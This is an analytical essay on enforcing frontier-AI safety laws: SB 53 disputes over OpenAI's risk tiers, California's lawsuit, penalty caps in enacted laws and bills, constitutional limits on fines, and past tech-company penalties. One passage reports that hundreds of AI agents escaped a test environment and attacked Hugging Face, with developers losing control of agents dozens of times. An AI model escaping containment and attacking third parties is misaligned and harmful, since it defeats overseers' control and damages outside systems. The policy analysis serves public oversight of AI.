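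An early accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating should have triggered extra safeguards under OpenAI's own framework. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Fortune also reported that the state Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Under the law, a company that writes its own rules can make a violation harder to prove by writing them vaguely.

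The next accusation involved a more specific promise, made in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) presented the framework as an explanation of how its practices fit the California law and the EU's code of practice. In it, the company commits to assessing each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The model should receive a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and each tier requires particular safeguards.

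OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them. In September the Midas Project alleged that the company had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had evaluated the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. The Midas Project answered that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

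Detection in this case was certain and took little effort, because anyone could compare the framework with the published safety reports. Proof should also be easier than in February, since the reports either include the tiers or do not. Still, OpenAI could argue that it assigned tiers internally, or that its other evaluations satisfy the duty to summarise its risk assessments. It has not publicly set out a defence in that detail. Penalties under SB 53 reach $1 million per violation, but only the Attorney General, not the watchdog that accused the company, can seek them.

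### What the Attorney General did

Attorney General Rob Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September, though mainly over a different matter. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes a formal investigation of that incident alongside wider monitoring of the industry's compliance with state law. The day the subpoena was served, Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

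California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing dangerous models without proper oversight. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The remedies Bonta wants include court orders, $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the surrender of any profits from the conduct, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

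A breach of SB 53 could still support such a case, because the unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice. But by early December 2026, almost three months after the public learned of the missing tiers, no penalty for them had been reported.

The lawsuit also provides rare evidence of how many incidents outsiders miss. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and it had publicly disclosed 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua. That share, about a third, is only coincidentally close to the share of accounting frauds that come to light, since many of the incidents may have broken no law and developers send their SB 53 incident reports to the state, not to the public. OpenAI's own count may also be incomplete, because the company says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

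Proof is the harder step here because most of the evidence is on the defendant's computers. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the investigation. If Bonta is right, the company is lowering p after the violation, much as Becker says high-income offenders do by using lawyers and appeals.

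California is trying to get better at detecting violations. The law firm Jenner & Block reported that Attorney General Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. For those checks to work, the state still needs more capacity to evaluate models and fuller reports of serious incidents.

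Four advocacy organisations bypassed the Attorney General in November by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies themselves, again under the unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order but no fine. Such suits make it more likely that someone brings a case, but they add to p × F only if disobeying the order leads to a penalty. Private plaintiffs, unlike prosecutors, must also show that they lost money or property.

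### The first European requests

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission sent more than 30 companies requests for information about safety, security and copyright on 1 September. No resulting finding or fine is known.

A request is an early step in enforcement, but the Act allows the Commission to fine a provider that ignores a formal request or answers it misleadingly. The Commission can also demand access to a model and evaluate it, whereas California has to obtain comparable evidence through subpoenas and litigation. However, sending letters to thirty companies at once takes little effort, and it is weak evidence of how many cases the Commission would be willing to take to a decision.

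### Punishing the innocent

More aggressive enforcement raises the chance of punishing companies that have done nothing wrong. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how this could happen, since a company might sincerely interpret an ambiguous rule differently from a court.

An informal model published in August 2026 adds this possibility to Becker's inequality. Its author reports having no formal training in computer science or game theory, but the algebra is short enough for anyone to check. A developer can join a regulated system and obey its rules, join and cheat, or stay outside. Let e be the chance that an honest member suffers a sanction by mistake. Cheating then adds only p − e to the chance of punishment, because honesty doesn't bring complete safety. The developer prefers honesty to cheating if

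(p − e) × F > G

Here G is the full gain from the violation, including saved compliance costs and minus the cost of hiding. The developer must also prefer honest membership to staying outside. If membership is worth V and compliance costs C, this requires

V − C − e × F > 0

Together the two conditions confine the fine to a window:

G ÷ (p − e) < F < (V − C) ÷ e

In the model's example, where the units could be billions of dollars, a cheat gains 0.35 directly, saves 0.20 in compliance costs and spends 0.10 on concealment, so G is 0.45. Membership is worth 0.48, p is 0.50 and e is 0.06. To stop cheating, the fine must exceed 0.45 ÷ (0.50 − 0.06), or 1.02. To keep honest developers from leaving, it must stay below (0.48 − 0.20) ÷ 0.06, or 4.67.

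The window can close, leaving no fine that works. If p drops to 0.19, as in the earlier example, the lower limit rises to about 3.5, and a gain only a third larger would close the window. With p at 0.50, the gain would have to reach about 2.05, more than four times the original figure, to close it. Better detection widens the window by raising p. A more accurate court also widens it, sometimes even when it lets more violators go. For example, if stricter standards of proof cut p from 0.50 to 0.40 and e from 0.06 to 0.02, the window runs from 1.18 to 14.

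The numbers are invented, and the model covers one developer making one decision, without rivals. It also assumes that membership grows steadily more valuable as the system covers more of the world's AI capacity. The example sets V, the value of membership, by assuming 60 percent coverage. A fine of 1.46 gives equal margins against cheating and leaving, but at that fine honest developers would refuse to join if coverage fell below 36 percent.

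The upper limit matters most for a voluntary agreement or a small country. A developer can avoid California law only by giving up business there or moving. If access to the American market were worth $500 billion to a company after compliance costs, and it faced a 6 percent chance of wrongful punishment, only a fine above $8.3 trillion would drive it out. The lower limit for a $100 billion violation would be $227 billion. Other obstacles would keep fines well below the level that would drive out honest firms.

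### Governments and their champions

The government itself is one obstacle to prosecution. It is reluctant to punish a company that has won the race, and it may also be reluctant to punish a national champion, a company whose success serves the country, while the race is still on. Neither better monitoring nor stronger evidence will fix this.

In other industries, governments have dropped investigations or forgone prosecutions when they feared the wider consequences, even after uncovering a great deal about a company's conduct. In 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation of arms sales to Saudi Arabia by BAE Systems, the country's largest defence company, after Saudi threats to end cooperation against terrorism. In 2012 HSBC admitted to serious failures to prevent money laundering and paid $1.9 billion to avoid a criminal trial in the United States. A congressional staff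 report later found that senior Justice Department officials had overruled prosecutors who wanted to charge the bank, partly because they feared that charges would harm the financial system.

An AI developer can make the same kind of argument about competition with China, and it can also threaten to leave. When Bonta agreed not to oppose OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, he announced that the company had promised, among other concessions, to stay in California. A state that values a company's presence that much has a reason to enforce the law less strictly against it.

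Yet Bonta sued OpenAI a year later. Boone reported that at least eight other states had already sued it over harm they attribute to ChatGPT. Reluctance is less of a problem where many authorities can act, because a company has to win over all of them. If each of ten authorities had an independent 10 percent chance of prosecuting, the chance of at least one prosecution would be 65 percent. The real figure is lower, because the authorities rely on much the same evidence and face similar political pressure. Foreign regulators also help, because the European Commission has no national champion to protect among American developers. But a draft bill in the US House of Representatives would, Mills reports, override state laws on AI development for three years, which would leave fewer authorities able to bring a case.

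Becker's warning that juries may balk at very high punishments probably applies to prosecutors too. A government might be willing to fine its national champion $10 billion but hesitate over $200 billion, which could cripple the company. Suppose the chance of prosecution is 0.5 for the smaller fine and 0.05 for the larger one, with the other steps as in the original example. The expected penalties are then $1.9 billion and $3.8 billion, so a fine twenty times larger only doubles the deterrent. Both amounts are far below the $100 billion that an illegal training run might be worth.

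## What the law allows as a penalty

Even the smaller of those two fines, $10 billion, is more than most developers could owe under any current law on frontier AI. The EU's cap would allow it only against Alphabet, the only one of the five leading developers with enough revenue. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. A cap like this limits F, the size of the sanction, so better detection and prosecution cannot raise the expected penalty above the cap. A $1 million cap therefore cannot deter a violation worth $2 million to the developer, even if every violator pays.

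### The maximums in statutes and bills

The table below lists enacted laws first, then bills before the US Congress, none of which has passed. The most detailed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. The figures for the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut their models down, come from *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill to outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks.

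| Law or bill | Status | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | in force | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | enacted | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | in force | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | bill, since revised | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per violation per day for breaching an emergency order |
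| AI Kill Switch Act | bill | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | bill | "corporate death penalty" for companies, up to 20 years in prison for individuals |

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, ten times the final amounts. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the penalties down before signing the act that December.

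The EU's cap on fines is the same for obstructing an investigation or ignoring an order to reduce a risk as it is for the violation under investigation.

The FRONTIER Act sets a penalty of $10,000 a day for operating a frontier model without registering, one of the smaller sums in the bill. That comes to $3.65 million a year for a company that, by the bill's definition, has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

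The highest daily penalties are for companies that defy an order to stop. Under the July text, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order lasts up to 90 and can be renewed. A developer that ignored one of each for the full 135 days would owe up to $1.35 billion if a court counted one violation a day. By default, the orders also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, which makes them hard to evade.

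More recent proposals rely on the power to block a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, but like the other two it would let the government stop a dangerous model. The SAFE AI Act would also include civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, 2026), which gives no amount.

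Federal law could also remove the states' penalties. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The federal penalty would have been larger than the states' for violations lasting more than a few days. A draft Anthropic bill that leaked in October would have overridden the same laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that it would also have required the Commerce Department to seek a federal court's permission to block a model. The three later bills leave stronger state laws in place, so a developer could face federal and state penalties for the same conduct.

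### How each cap scales

The largest gain that a capped penalty can deter is the cap multiplied by p, the sanction probability, so a p of 0.5 gives half the cap. The table below applies this to the main designs, including a cap set as a share of training cost. California's legislature chose that design in Senate Bill 1047, the forerunner of SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024.

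| Design | Example | Maximum penalty | Largest gain deterred at p = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed sum | SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Sum per day | FRONTIER Act, $1 million a day for a year | $365 million | $183 million |
| Sum per day, for defiance | AI Kill Switch Act, $20 million a day for a year | $7.3 billion | $3.65 billion |
| Share of turnover | EU AI Act, turnover of $50 billion | $1.5 billion | $750 million |
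| Share of training cost | SB 1047, first violation, $1 billion of computing | $100 million | $50 million |

A fixed sum does not vary with the size of the company or the length of the violation. If OpenAI broke SB 53 three times in 2026, as the Midas Project alleges, the most it could owe is $3 million. Its revenue is about $50 billion a year, so it takes in that amount roughly every half hour.

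Daily penalties grow with time, which suits violations that a company can end whenever it likes. If OpenAI had to publish a risk tier for one model by 1 July and still had not done so on 1 December, the maximum penalty at $1 million a day would be $153 million. In the earlier example, skipping a safety report was worth $20 million, so at p = 0.5 the penalty had to exceed $40 million. A daily penalty of $1 million exceeds that amount after 40 days, and from then on publishing late is cheaper than not publishing.

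The same design is weak against short violations. Releasing a model a month early was worth $2.6 billion in the same example, but thirty days at $20 million a day come to $600 million, or an expected penalty of $300 million at p = 0.5. For an illegal training run, the penalty stops growing on the day the run ends, perhaps after three months, unless the law also prohibits using the resulting model. In that case, it keeps growing for as long as the company keeps the model in service.

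Turnover caps scale with the size of the company. The Commission considers how long an infringement lasted when it sets a fine, but the maximum is the same after a week as after two years.

SB 1047 capped the penalty at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at market prices, and at 30 percent for later violations. The penalty applied only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The advantage of basing the cap on computing is that any company training a frontier model must spend heavily on it, whatever its revenue. But at p = 0.5, a 10 percent cap adds an average of at most 5 percent to the cost of computing, which will rarely deter a company that considers the model worth training.

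None of these designs comes near deterring the illegal training run worth $100 billion, which would take a fine above $200 billion at p = 0.5. At $20 million a day, a company would have to defy an order for 10,000 days, or more than 27 years, to owe that much. Under the EU's cap, it would need a turnover of $6.7 trillion. Under SB 1047, the run would have had to cost $2 trillion. The estimate of p for such a run was only 0.19, which would reduce every figure in the last column by more than half.

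### How courts count violations

How courts count violations can matter more than the maximum penalty for each one. California's unfair competition law, which Attorney General Bonta is using against OpenAI, allows up to $2,500 per violation, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53. But courts may count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of some 240,000 violations. If a court found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each person as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion.

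This route works only for conduct that reaches many people. A prosecutor would struggle to divide a secret training run into more than a few violations.

### Capital without revenue

Revenue does not show how much a laboratory can gain or pay if it raises money to build transformative AI and sells little in the meantime. Safe Superintelligence, a company co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had no product when investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025. The EU caps fines at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for such a company with no turnover is €15 million. At p = 0.5, that fine deters gains of up to €7.5 million.

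American definitions have a similar gap. SB 53 penalizes only developers with revenue above $500 million, a figure that the AI Kill Switch Act also uses. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to meet thresholds for both AI spending and revenue, so a laboratory that had spent $10 billion on AI and earned $40 million would escape the duties of a large developer. It would still have to obey emergency orders, which apply to any frontier developer.

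The turnover used to set the EU's cap can also lag behind a company's growth, because it comes from the preceding financial year. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in twelve months. Three percent of a year's revenue is $168 million at the earlier rate and about $2 billion at the later one. Even the larger sum is only 0.14 percent of the $1.5 trillion at which Anthropic listed. For Alphabet, the same calculation gives about $15 billion, or roughly 0.4 percent of its market value. Relative to company value, the cap is therefore almost three times as high for Alphabet as for Anthropic, although Alphabet makes much of its money from a search engine that no AI rule threatens.

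A cap based on AI spending would handle these cases better. Three percent of $10 billion in spending is $300 million, whether or not the laboratory has sold anything. Regulators would need reliable figures for that spending, which they would also need to apply the FRONTIER Act's spending test.

### A penalty of twice the gain

Under the general federal sentencing statute for crimes, a court can fine an offender up to twice the gross gain or twice the gross loss from the offence, whichever is greater. This maximum applies even where the law that creates the crime sets a smaller fine, unless that law expressly excludes it.

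The FRONTIER Act makes wilful violation of an emergency order a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation and up to ten years in prison. The penalty clause does not exclude the general federal rule that allows a fine of up to twice the gain from an offense. A developer that gained $100 billion by wilfully defying an order might therefore face a fine of $200 billion instead of $1 million. This would be the only sanction in the bill comparable in size to the developer's potential gain.

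However, prosecutors would have to prove the size of the gain beyond reasonable doubt, because the Supreme Court held in *Southern Union v. United States* (2012) that a jury must find any fact that raises the maximum fine. This would be hard, since a few months' lead in a race has no agreed dollar value. A judge may also refuse to use the rule if calculating the gain would unduly complicate sentencing. And a fine of twice the gain is enough only if more than half of all violators pay it. At p = 0.19, the expected penalty is 38 percent of the gain, so the violation is still worthwhile.

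### Constitutional ceilings

Legislators could raise all of these caps, but the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids excessive fines. The leading case is *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), about a man who tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The government sought all of the money, although taking it abroad would have been legal if he had reported it. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a fine is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offence. It noted that the sentencing guidelines set a maximum fine of $5,000, that the money was lawful and that the government had lost only information.

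Most duties of frontier developers are also duties to report, so the case seems to weigh against large fines for breaching them. But the Court stressed that the man's silence had no connection to any other crime. A developer that omits a report to hide an illegal training run would have a much weaker argument against a large fine. The justices also said that choosing punishments is primarily a job for legislatures, which gives a high statutory maximum some protection.

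The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Excessive Fines Clause protects corporations. Colorado's highest court held in 2019 that it does, in a case about a hotel company that owed $841,200 in daily fines for lacking workers' compensation insurance. It also held that judges should compare each day's fine with that day's offence rather than look only at the total. If other courts agree, daily fines are the kind of large penalty most likely to be upheld, because $20 million a day is easier to defend than a single fine of $7.3 billion, the same amount over a year.

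The constitutional guarantee of due process sets a different limit on punitive damages, which juries award in private lawsuits to punish a defendant. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Alabama courts had awarded $2 million in punitive damages to a buyer who lost $4,000 because BMW had repainted his new car without telling him. The Supreme Court struck down the award and told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm and what civil penalties exist for similar conduct. Under the last factor, a $1 million statutory cap gives an AI developer an argument against a large jury award.

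*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) added that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. If an AI accident did $2 billion of damage, a punitive award of nine times that amount plus the compensation would total $20 billion. At p = 0.5, this would deter a gain of up to $10 billion, far more than most statutory caps would. Courts can also consider the harm that conduct was likely to cause, which helps when a disaster was narrowly avoided.

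The same case directly challenges Becker's reasoning for dividing a fine by p, the probability of punishment. Utah's Supreme Court had defended $145 million in punitive damages, on top of $1 million in compensation, partly because State Farm, an insurer, would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. The US Supreme Court replied that this had little to do with the harm the Campbells had suffered, and that a defendant's wealth cannot justify an otherwise unconstitutional award. A jury therefore can't safely multiply damages to make up for violators who escape punishment.

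A legislature has more room to set large penalties, because the due-process test for statutory penalties is older and looser. In 1919 the Supreme Court used that test to uphold a $75 penalty against a railway for overcharging a passenger by 66 cents, a ratio of more than 100 to 1. So Congress could probably set larger fines to make up for a low probability of punishment, especially if it recorded its reasons.

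In the EU, penalties must be proportionate under the Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the AI Act calls for fines that are effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine that the Commission imposes under the Act. The Commission's guidelines for antitrust fines are closer to Becker than American case law on punitive damages is, because they allow one increase for companies with a very large turnover and another to make the fine exceed the gain from the infringement. Neither increase can take the fine above antitrust law's ceiling of 10 percent of turnover. The AI Act's ceiling for general-purpose models is less than a third of that, so proportionality will rarely require a lower fine.

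It's hard to predict whether a court would uphold a $200 billion fine for an illegal training run that hurt nobody. That would depend on whether the judges measured the offence by its actual damage, the disaster it risked or the developer's gain. But legislators could multiply most current caps on fines by a hundred before coming near any plausible constitutional limit.

### The case for low caps

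Supporters of low caps have three serious arguments. The first is that a careful company may break the rules by accident, because they are new and vaguely worded. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) likewise argues that AI systems already in use have the traits forbidden by the bill with the harshest penalties. If that is right, the bill would threaten companies with dissolution for products they sell today.

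The best reason for California's low cap seems to be that a higher one would make safety frameworks vaguer. SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking frameworks they write themselves, so they can reduce their risk by promising less. If the penalty were $1 billion, a developer's lawyers would delete every specific promise, and the public would learn less. At $1 million, a company can afford to make specific commitments.

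The third argument is that a law requiring only transparency does not need large penalties, because customers, investors and prosecutors can act on the published reports under other laws. On this view, the fine is only a reminder to publish. Low penalties are also easier to enact, as the tenfold cut in New York suggests. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports a maximum of $1 million per violation in the June draft of the federal bill. Even that draft drew objections from industry, including one to its audits and data-sharing requirements.

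Critics of low caps can answer that a cap is only a maximum. SB 53 already requires courts to set the penalty according to the severity of the violation, and a judge who can impose $1 billion can still impose $10,000 for an honest mistake. Procedural safeguards protect innocent developers more precisely than a low cap does. The FRONTIER Act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, normally gives a developer a chance to fix the problem before an emergency order, and requires the Secretary of Commerce to justify that order at a hearing. Hashim reports a complaint that Anthropic's draft protects developers too much, because it would require a court deciding whether to block a model to weigh the harm to the developer, its users and the public from blocking it, but not the harm from leaving it in use.

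Having a regulator set minimum contents, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have done, would address the worry about empty frameworks too, because a company could no longer escape a large fine by promising nothing.

The transparency argument is the weakest of the three, because a small fine for a missing report deters only companies with nothing serious to hide. A low cap is defensible for a late or incomplete document, but not for concealment or defying an order to stop, because every frontier developer can afford the fine.

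## Whether record fines have changed large technology firms

A company that can easily afford a fine may treat it as a cost of doing business. Regulators and courts have tried to prevent this by imposing very large penalties on technology companies. Alphabet and Meta have both paid such penalties and also build frontier AI, so their later conduct is the closest evidence of how a frontier developer would respond to a large fine.

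### Prices and sanctions

The complaint that a fine has become a cost of doing business relies on a distinction between prices and sanctions. Robert Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) defines a price as money that people must pay to do something the law permits, and a sanction as a penalty for doing something the law forbids. A parking permit has a price because it gives the driver a right to the space, while a parking fine is a sanction because the driver who pays it has still broken a rule.

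Prices and sanctions also create different incentives. A price raises a company's costs smoothly as it does more of something, while a sanction makes them jump as soon as it crosses the legal line. Suppose the law requires three months of safety tests before a release, and each month that a developer skips is worth $2.6 billion to it, as in the earlier example. Any shortfall brings an expected sanction of $10 billion. The developer completes the tests, because it would gain only $7.8 billion by skipping them all. It would do the same if the expected sanction were $8 billion. At $7 billion, it would skip all three months, since the sanction is the same however many it skips.

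Changing the size of a sanction often makes no difference to behaviour. Living Economics, an educational website that summarises Cooter's article, adds that most people obey a reasonable standard, so choosing the right standard may matter more than choosing the exact penalty. The exceptions treat a sanction as a price and decide how far to comply by multiplying the penalty by the chance of getting caught. Becker's theory assumes that every firm does this.

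Cooter recommended prices where officials can measure the harm of an act, and sanctions where they know how people should behave but can't measure the harm. By that standard, sanctions suit most duties of frontier developers. A legislature can decide that a company must test its models for dangerous abilities, but nobody knows how much harm a skipped test does to the public.

### An experiment with late parents

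*A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reports the best-known evidence that people can treat a fine as a price. The experiment took place at ten private day-care centres in Haifa. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted the parents who collected their children late. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child collected at least ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. Over the following weeks, lateness roughly doubled at the six centres and stayed about the same at the other four. When the six centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, lateness there remained high.

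Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and stopped feeling guilty once they were paying for the extra time. Or they may not have known what the centre would do about lateness, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was paying 10 shekels.

The second explanation applies more easily to companies. A developer that has never seen a regulator respond to a missing safety report may fear a public fight or a harsher law. After one $1 million fine, its lawyers know much better what to expect. The first explanation requires a sense of obligation, which a corporation lacks but many of its employees have. A safety researcher may find it harder to get a release delayed once the finance department can say what skipping the tests would cost.

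The experiment tested only a small fine, so it doesn't suggest that large fines backfire. Ten shekels was less than a seventh of an Israeli parking fine at the time, and a fine of several hundred shekels would probably have made most parents arrive on time. When a French city later fined late parents, lateness fell, whereas it had risen at the Haifa centres. The city charged more for longer delays, charged richer parents more, could exclude a child as a last resort, and justified the fine by the strain on staff, not the cost. Rules for companies can copy most of that design through daily penalties, fines based on turnover and the power to block a product.

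### The largest penalties so far

The table lists some of the largest penalties and settlements in the technology industry, along with smaller fines under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets special rules for the biggest online platforms. The last column uses revenue for the last full year before the penalty. Anthropic was growing too fast for a full-year figure to be very informative, so its figure uses four times its revenue for July to September 2025. Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

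| Year | Company and case | Amount | Share of annual revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | Google, EU, favouring its own shopping service | €2.42 billion | 3.0% |
| 2018 | Google, EU, restrictions on Android phones | €4.34 billion, later €4.125 billion | 4.6% |
| 2019 | Facebook, US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), privacy | $5 billion | 9.0% |
| 2023 | Meta, Ireland, sending Europeans' data to the US | €1.2 billion | 1.1% |
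| 2025 | Apple, DMA, app store rules | €500 million | 0.15% |
| 2025 | Meta, DMA, consent to personalised advertising | €200 million | 0.14% |
| 2025 | Google, EU, online advertising | €2.95 billion | 1.0% |
| 2025 | Anthropic, settlement with authors, copyright | $1.5 billion | 27% |
| 2025 | Amazon, settlement with the FTC, Prime subscriptions | $2.5 billion | 0.4% |
| 2026 | Google, DMA, search results and app store | €890 million | 0.25% |
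| 2026 | Meta, settlement with US states, child safety | up to $17.1 billion | 8.5% |
| 2026 | Meta, New Mexico, misleading users | $25 billion, before appeals | 12% |

The two largest sums are American and both date from 2026, despite Europe's reputation for heavy fines. Fischer (2026), in *Big Tech's regulatory reckoning crosses the Atlantic*, calculates that Meta's settlement with the states exceeds the combined European fines on American technology companies over the past decade, which total well over $15 billion. Part of the settlement depends on whether other platforms join it.

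Anthropic paid the most relative to its size. Authors had sued it for downloading pirated books, and it agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works and to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models. The settlement was larger than the company's revenue for the quarter, but only a thousandth of its value when it listed fourteen months later. Nobody can say how much of that value came from the books.

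Authorities also tend to impose fines far below the legal maximum. The DMA would have allowed a fine of 10 percent of Alphabet's turnover in 2026, about forty times what the Commission imposed. In New Mexico, the judge said the law would justify a penalty of more than $219 billion against Meta and then ordered a ninth of that (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*). F in Becker's inequality should therefore be the fine a developer is likely to face, not the legal maximum. If the Commission treated a developer with $50 billion in turnover as leniently under the AI Act as it treated Google under the DMA, the fine would be about $38 million instead of the maximum $1.5 billion. The Commission would presumably be harsher with a company that had hidden a dangerous training run.

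### Facebook after the 2019 fine

In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion for a repeat violation. It had promised in a 2012 settlement not to mislead users about their privacy. After the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data from up to 87 million profiles, the FTC found that Facebook had broken that promise. The fine was about 23 percent of Facebook's 2018 profit.

Facebook warned investors in April to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion. When newspapers reported in July that the FTC had approved a $5 billion settlement, the company's shares rose by nearly 2 percent, which suggests that investors were relieved. Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, argued that Facebook might have gained more than $5 billion from its violations. The majority replied that a court would probably have awarded much less.

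The settlement did change how Facebook works internally. It had to review the privacy risks of every new product, submit to an outside assessor and have Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, personally certify compliance. By early 2025 the company, now called Meta, said it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019, more than the fine. But in 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking the new order too, citing gaps the assessor had found. Meta disputed the accusation and called it a political stunt.

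A smaller case in Washington State is clearer evidence of a fine failing to deter. In 2018, Facebook (now Meta) paid $238,000 to settle claims that it had not kept the political advertising records required by state law. The state later sued the company again over the same requirement. According to the Washington State Attorney General's Office, a judge found 822 intentional violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $24.66 million. Meta's revenue at the time was about that much every two hours.

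New Mexico's $25 billion judgment against Meta came seven years after the FTC's fine but concerned many of the same events, so it should not count as another relapse. Jurors found that 26 statements by Meta and its leaders, about privacy, hate speech and other policies, had been misleading. They multiplied the statements by the roughly 1.7 million New Mexicans who might have seen each one and arrived at more than 43 million violations. Knauth and Novak Jones quote lawyers who expect Meta to challenge that method on appeal, because the state did not have to prove that any particular person saw a statement.

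New Mexico had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, arguing that Meta would change only if the sum affected its share price. The penalty failed that test, because Meta's shares traded about 2 percent higher after the judge announced it, according to MPR News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).

However, that is a poor test, because a share price responds only to surprises, and investors had known about the verdict for almost four weeks. If they had expected $35 billion, the lower award saved Meta $10 billion, enough to lift its shares by about 0.7 percent. Many probably also expected an appeal court to reduce the award, and Meta was due to report its quarterly earnings that afternoon. The judgment is still expensive for Meta, because the debt grows by 15 percent a year until the company pays (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*), which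 adds $3.75 billion in the first year. Even a fall in the share price would have shown only that shareholders expected to lose money, not that managers would change what they do.

### Google's European cases

Google has received six European competition fines. The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion EU fine, in ‘constructive’ talks* (2026) puts the total at €10.38 billion, excluding a 2019 fine that a court annulled. The EU's top court upheld the largest fine in July 2026, eight years after the Commission imposed it, according to Xinhua's *EU top court upholds 4.1-bln-euro antitrust fine against Google* (2026).

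Google changed its products after each of the first two fines. It began running its shopping service as a separate business that bids against rivals for space in the search results. It offered owners of new Android phones in Europe a choice of search engines and let phone makers license its app store without its search app. These changes did little for its competitors, and Google still handles about nine in ten European searches.

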